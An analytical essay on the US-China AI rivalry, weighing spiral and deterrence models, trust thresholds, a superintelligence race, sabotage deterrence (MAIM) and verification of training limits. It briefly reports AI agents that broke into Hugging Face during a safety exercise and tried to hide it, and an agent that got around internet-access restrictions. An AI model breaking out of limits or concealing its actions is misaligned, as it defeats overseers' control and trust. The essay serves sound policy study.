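Bell and Quek's *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025) tests other remedies using surveys conducted in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. The surveys prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The first prompt draws on one of Jervis's two variables, so the result is discouraging for his remedies, at least as messages to the public. The surveys could not test the effect of making real offensive and defensive weapons easier to tell apart.

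Intuition may also favour the deterrence model, regardless of what China does. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, finds that people rely more on the model when they think intuitively, and that careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. The evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy elites. *The Damocles Delusion* finds, in experiments in the United States and China, that feeling that their own state is powerful makes people perceive greater threats. If so, China may not become less fearful as it catches up, and a larger American lead may not calm Washington.

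Yet pressure can make it harder for a rival to concede. In a 2015 experiment in China by Quek and Johnston, respondents approved more of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute when the leader gave certain reasons, such as the harm conflict would do to China's development. But approval fell below its starting level when the leader backed down after American military threats. Chinese leaders may find it similarly awkward to be seen giving in to chip controls, though these are not military threats.

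Most of these studies concern the public, but the people who make China policy in Washington disagree more than their reputation suggests. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500, and found a noticeable variety of views on China. About a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure, and many participants perceived a degree of groupthink or "hawkflation". Lin and Ralston (2026) likewise found only weak evidence of an American consensus on how threatening China is or how to interpret its signals. Someone in Beijing who reads only official American statements would probably overestimate how many Americans have settled on the deterrence model.

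### Companies and civilian uses

American AI companies compete mainly with one another for customers, staff and investment, and so do Chinese ones. OpenAI would still have to keep up with Google if China had no AI industry. Both models, however, assume that states build in response to each other. Company spending may therefore belong in the grievance term of Richardson's equations, which represents the part of a buildup that does not depend on the rival's arms.

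AI also differs from a missile in being useful in peacetime, which raises the level of trust a state needs before it will hold back. In the game of trust, with the payoffs used for the two advisers, a security seeker needed trust of at least 0.67 to hold back. If building AI also brings a commercial gain of 0.3, whatever the other side does, the threshold rises to 0.87. With a gain of 0.6, it passes 1, so the state builds even when it is certain that its rival is a security seeker and would hold back. Such a state is not greedy, since it wants nothing that belongs to its rival, but its behaviour looks the same from outside as that of a greedy state.

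A build-up that begins for commercial reasons can still set off a spiral if the rival sees a military purpose in it. Companies have an incentive to encourage this interpretation. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that American developers needed lighter regulation partly because of competition from China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay on AI race scenarios, quotes one in which developers believe they must continue or "catastrophically lose to China". The rivalry may also help companies collect data. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online experiment in which reminders of the conflict made Chinese internet users more willing to share their personal data.

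Commercial interests can also work against the spiral. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States, and the relaxations of 2025 suited his company well. If commerce explains much of American policy, neither fear of China nor greed towards it would predict when Washington tightens or relaxes the rules.

Researchers can test how much the international rivalry matters to the companies more easily than they can test what either government ultimately wants. If American companies invest mainly to stay ahead of China, they should slow down when Chinese laboratories fall behind, whereas a Chinese setback should make little difference if they invest mainly to beat each other.

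## What AI restraint could and could not achieve between the United States and China

Restraint between the United States and China depends on the properties of AI as well as on what the two governments want. Jervis asked whether a weapon gives the advantage to attack or defence, and whether rivals can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. With AI, it also matters whether one country could see that the other had stopped, and how quickly either could start again.

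### What the technology allows

It is hard to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help an intruder break into them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a scheme by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. It classifies a technology by how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how far it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more secrets if the technology is widely integrated. Both problems apply to AI, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

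They are more hopeful about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A project to build it would probably need the very largest data centres, and no economy depends on it yet because it doesn't exist. This argument is reasonable, but companies also train ordinary commercial models in some of their largest data centres, so the boundary may be less clear than it sounds. The boundary also doesn't separate defence from attack, because a country that built superintelligence out of fear would need the same computers as one that wanted to dominate its rivals. A security seeker therefore can't show its aims by choosing a defensive version, as it could by building a fortress instead of a bomber.

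How much advantage a lead would give is much less certain. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The system would also have to undermine nuclear retaliation, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines. If either condition failed, a country that fell behind would still have time to catch up or a way to deter an attack.

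The United States currently has a large lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. A loss of 2 per cent would leave the advantage at 9.8 to one. If these figures are about right, Washington could adopt such rules without trusting China, but Beijing would learn little about American aims from such a small concession.

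A halt would be partly visible because satellites can photograph large data centres. Katzke and Futerman point out that such photographs reveal little that an adversary does not already know. This matters because the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control usually fails when monitoring close enough to prove compliance would also expose a state to attack. However, a photograph cannot show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman propose also relying on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

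A halt in training is also easy to reverse. A navy needs years to replace a scrapped battleship, but a company that has paused a training run can resume it at any time if it still has the chips. A pause is therefore safer for a frightened state, but also less convincing to its rival.

### The trust threshold when a lead might be decisive

The two advisers from the game of trust, whose trust in the rival was 0.8 and 0.3, can now consider superintelligence. Their threshold for restraint was 0.67, with g at 0.5 and l, the loss from misplaced trust, at 1. Suppose that falling behind would be a catastrophe, so that l is 9. The threshold becomes

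9 / (9 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.95.

For the trusting adviser, holding back is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, while arming is still worth 0.4. She therefore recommends a build-up, although her opinion of China has not changed. Someone who hears only her recommendation could easily mistake her for a hawk.

Verification can change an adviser's recommendation without teaching her anything about China's aims. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of finding a secret project in time for the United States to catch up, which reduces the loss from 9 to 0.2. The expected loss from misplaced trust is then 9 − 8.8d. The trusting adviser will accept restraint if this is no more than 2, so the inspectors have to catch about four secret projects in five. The doubtful adviser will accept it only if the expected loss is below about 0.21, which requires them to catch 998 in 1,000. Inspection might also deter a greedy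 China from cheating, so the calculation somewhat understates its value. Even so, imperfect inspection is much more likely to win over people who already trust China than people who don't.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which trust is again not enough. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival therefore builds, even though it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that China would hold back too. It would hold back if it thought the risk of losing control was above 20 per cent, even if its view of China did not change.

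They think the true dangers are large enough to favour restraint, and they illustrate this with a small game. If the payoffs are read in the order that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With trust t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 1 + t, so a state needs trust of only one in nine, or 0.11, to hold back. Even the doubtful adviser would hold back. On the scale used for the advisers, these payoffs set l at 0.11 instead of 9.

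The thresholds of 0.11 and 0.95 follow from different views of superintelligence, and neither depends on a particular view of China. A race advocate thinks losing the race is far worse than being in it, whereas Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply that being in the race is nearly as bad as losing it. The numbers are only illustrative, but someone who wants to change another person's mind about restraint should find out which view that person holds before arguing about Beijing's intentions.

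### The case for mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence also show why it would be dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps using cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the attack limited. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the case for racing; did not know about the project, which is unlikely given its size; or expected to win the race itself, in which case the United States might lose.

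A country that avoided war would still have to control the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, though they do not estimate how likely that is. Competition would leave less time to make the system safe. The few people who controlled it would also have enormous power over their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

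They assume that China is a security seeker, meaning that it is rational, well informed and mainly concerned with its own survival. They do so for the sake of argument, because advocates of racing say that the United States must race to protect itself and not to expand. But many of those advocates would call only the United States a security seeker. A greedy China might prefer winning the race to mutual restraint.

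Even a greedy China might not race if it feared the technology. Suppose it values victory at 2, mutual restraint at 1 and loss of control at −10. If it could win unopposed, it would prefer racing to restraint only if it put the chance of losing control below one in 12. A shared danger can thus partly replace trust, as Schelling and Halperin argued for nuclear weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Restraint then depends on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be, and neither has said so clearly. President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but added that it had some bad elements.

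Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a different case in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. That step requires no trust in China, and only the third has to include Beijing.

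But Amodei is not simply a spiral theorist. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". They think this would give China and Russia good reason to worry. Amodei's company still wants to keep advanced chips from China. Slowing down at home while preserving a lead is a consistent policy, and the lead may be what makes slowing down seem safe, but Beijing has less reason to find this policy reassuring.

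### The case for a lead, and for threats

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. It warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), also of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the party close the gap. The main objection here is to the political system that would gain influence, so the argument does not depend on China planning an attack. China could not answer that objection by cutting its arms or proving that it was afraid.

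American officials give a more military reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He assumes that China, or people using its models, will exploit whatever capability they have. Yet he supports talks, so he presumably thinks China can keep at least some kinds of agreement.

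Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, seems to see China as a strong rival that will bargain if the United States is strong too. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he denies that Washington wants to strangle China or change its regime, but insists on "a favorable balance of power" in the region. He thinks the Chinese understand the difference. But a balance that favours the United States does not favour China, and Beijing has to plan for what a later administration might do with it. Colby's assurance resembles the one MacDonald gave the Japanese about the British navy.

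In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats rather than a lead in AI. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each major power can sabotage a rival's destabilising AI project, for example by cyberattack, and this threat discourages all of them from starting one. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and contrast it with calls for one country to seize a monopoly through superintelligence. They say they are not advocating attacks.

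MAIM could restrain China whether it is motivated by greed or fear. A greedy China would hold back because sabotage would make its project fail, and a frightened China could hold back because it had the means to stop an American project. MAIM does assume that Beijing can be deterred and that each side can recognise a project worth sabotaging. It is a form of arms control enforced by threat, so it might produce restraint without a treaty or trust.

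Katzke and Futerman consider much the same fact, that rivals would be willing to attack a project, but see it as a likely cause of war. The main reason to share their worry is that a state could attack by mistake. If each side had a 2 per cent chance every year of mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for superintelligence and attacking it, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about one in three. Preparations for sabotage are also hard to distinguish from preparations for war. A state may need to break into a data centre's network beforehand to be able to sabotage it quickly, and the owner will not know whether the intruder means to deter it or to cripple it.

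### What each measure could reveal

Washington would learn more about China from some of the actual and proposed measures than from others. The table lists the responses each model predicts. Beijing could draw up the same table about the United States.

| Measure | If China is mainly afraid | If China is mainly greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of military decisions | It agrees to define the decisions and discuss ways to check them | It repeats the principle but avoids details that would bind it |
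| Incident channel and dialogue | It reports its own serious accidents early | It reports little and uses American reports to its advantage |
| Pauses by American companies | It has little reason to respond, since Washington did not order them | It helps Chinese companies use the time to catch up |
| Easier access to American chips | It slows its own chip programme or relaxes its mineral controls | It takes the chips for its own build-up and asks for better ones |
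| A verified limit on training | It accepts workable inspection and keeps to the limit | It seeks to bind the United States more tightly, or prepares to cheat |

Some of these responses would be weak evidence of the Chinese government's aims. Chinese companies, for example, would want to use an American pause to catch up, whatever those aims were.

### Human control of military decisions

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement could reduce the risk of an accident if it made either military more careful about automating its command systems. But it was almost useless as a costly signal, because a greedy leader has as much reason as a frightened one to keep machines from controlling nuclear weapons. The agreement also concerned procedures that outsiders cannot normally inspect.

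Little further cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. This is evidence against the hope that one easy agreement will quickly build confidence for harder ones, but only weak evidence against the spiral model, because the agreement had not required either side to give anything up.

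According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreeing that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions of any kind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi said the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

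This understanding could require a greater sacrifice than the one about nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their adversaries. If an officer had to approve each strike, the armed forces would lose some of that speed. But a defender under surprise attack needs speed too, so refusing such a rule would not prove that a state is greedy. The governments also have not said whether approval of a whole operation would be enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and a foreign inspector would struggle to tell whether an officer had really made a decision or just clicked on the machine's recommendation.

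### The incident channel and the dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November for the next round, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had set it for the 27th. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Xi and Trump did discuss AI in Shenzhen a week before that date, but their conversation does not replace a working session between the people who would have to run the channel.

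Bessent, who leads the American side, said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he mentions uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are sensible subjects for rivals to discuss, because both can fear a terrorist with a biological weapon even if they distrust each other.

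The channel is best suited to the conflict trap that Acemoglu and Wolitzky described, in which one side misreads an event and the other does not know it. Suppose Beijing puts the probability that the United States is a security seeker, rather than greedy, at 0.50. Each year, either type has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of an AI agent that breaks into a Chinese network, and a greedy United States has a further 15 per cent chance of breaking in on purpose. If Beijing discovers a break-in, its estimate should fall to 0.20. But if Washington hands over technical records that show the break-in was an accident, the estimate should stay at 0.50. An assurance without records would leave it at 0.20, because a greedy United States would give the same assurance.

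Such accidents have already happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Without such a threshold, if China reported nothing, Washington could not tell whether it had hidden an accident or had thought it too small to mention.

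If a government reported an embarrassing accident before its rival discovered it, that would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than many warm statements, because a state planning to exploit its rival should be reluctant to reveal a weakness. Concealing a serious incident would be evidence of the opposite, although a state that only wants security might also stay quiet for fear of exposing a weakness.

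Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw the dialogue as a way to build confidence. In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to "strategic stability" between the countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, while Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss a narrower topic, what developers must do before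 they release a system.

### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

The most visible restraint of 2026 came from companies. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *Path to Astra* later explained that OpenAI had kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

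These pauses give Beijing almost no evidence about American intentions. The companies acted because their own systems had misbehaved, and they would have had the same reason to do so whether their government was greedy or frightened. Osgood's plan would require asking Chinese companies to reciprocate. The American companies did not ask, so a lack of response would not show that China ignores restraint. The pauses do show that leading developers can stop for safety reasons during a race, and how quickly they can start again. They also show how much outsiders rely on companies' voluntary announcements, because a satellite would probably not have revealed that one type of training had stopped.

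A pause that Washington organised and invited China to join would be different. If China refused a fair invitation and sped up, that would count against the view that it was racing mainly out of fear of the United States, unless it had reason to think the American pause was a trick. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

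### Access to chips

Selling China better chips carries a different risk from pausing a training run because the United States cannot take the chips back. If China were greedy, the chips would be a cumulative gain. If it were frightened, the sales might reassure it no more than those of 2025 did. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as China tried to build its own supply. Easing the controls would probably not slow that effort unless Beijing expected the new policy to last.

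Renting computing power to Chinese companies in American-controlled data centres would be a more reversible concession. The owner can cut off a customer as soon as it sees a dangerous use, so the United States would lose less if its trust were misplaced. But a frightened China would want to escape that power to cut off supply. In any case, the American rules of November 2026 tightened restrictions on remote access.

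China's commerce ministry then threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". If Washington relaxed a chip rule and Beijing responded by continuing to allow the mineral exports, that would give the spiral model some support, though a greedy state might make the same trade. The evidence would be better if each country kept easing its controls even when the other could not immediately punish it for stopping.

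### A verified limit on training

A mutual limit on the largest training runs would test the spiral and deterrence models more severely, but the governments would first have to agree on its level. With a tenfold American advantage in computing power, a common ceiling at the current American level would stop the United States but let China keep building. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead, much as the naval treaty of 1922 preserved one over Japan. China has reason to prefer the common ceiling and the United States the freeze, even if both are security seekers. But Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so a limit need not make American officials abandon their main aim.

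The limit would be safer if each side could restart quickly. Suppose a forbidden run takes 100 days and inspectors discover it after 30. If the other country still has its chips and begins its own run the next day, it finishes about a month after the cheater. If it had dismantled its data centres and needed 200 days to rebuild them, it would not have started when the cheater finished. Keeping the chips reduces what a country loses by trusting a cheater, but it also leaves both countries only 100 days from completing a forbidden run. The arrangement would still fail if a one-month head start were decisive.

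A frightened China might refuse to let inspectors into its data centres for fear that they would learn how to attack the sites. This fear would be stronger the more seriously the United States threatened the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. Washington should therefore hesitate to take a refusal as proof that China means to cheat. It would learn more by offering verification methods that expose less about the sites, such as separating the computers used for training from those used by the armed forces, and seeing whether China still refused. IFP recommends using the current dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits before anyone agrees to them. That work would be worth starting even if the two governments expect to remain rivals.

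A limit that worked could lower the chance of war or of losing control of a superintelligent system, but it would not be enough for détente, because China would still claim Taiwan and the United States would still want a favourable balance of power in Asia. The friendlier relations of late 2026 came before any binding limit on AI, which fits the view that political change comes first. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts about how long this "fragile US-China detente" can last. Many Chinese strategists share those doubts. Minval Politika's *Китай готовится к завершению эпохи разрядки*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Affairs article, reports a tacit consensus in Beijing that American hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before. It says China is therefore trying to secure what it can in his last two years.
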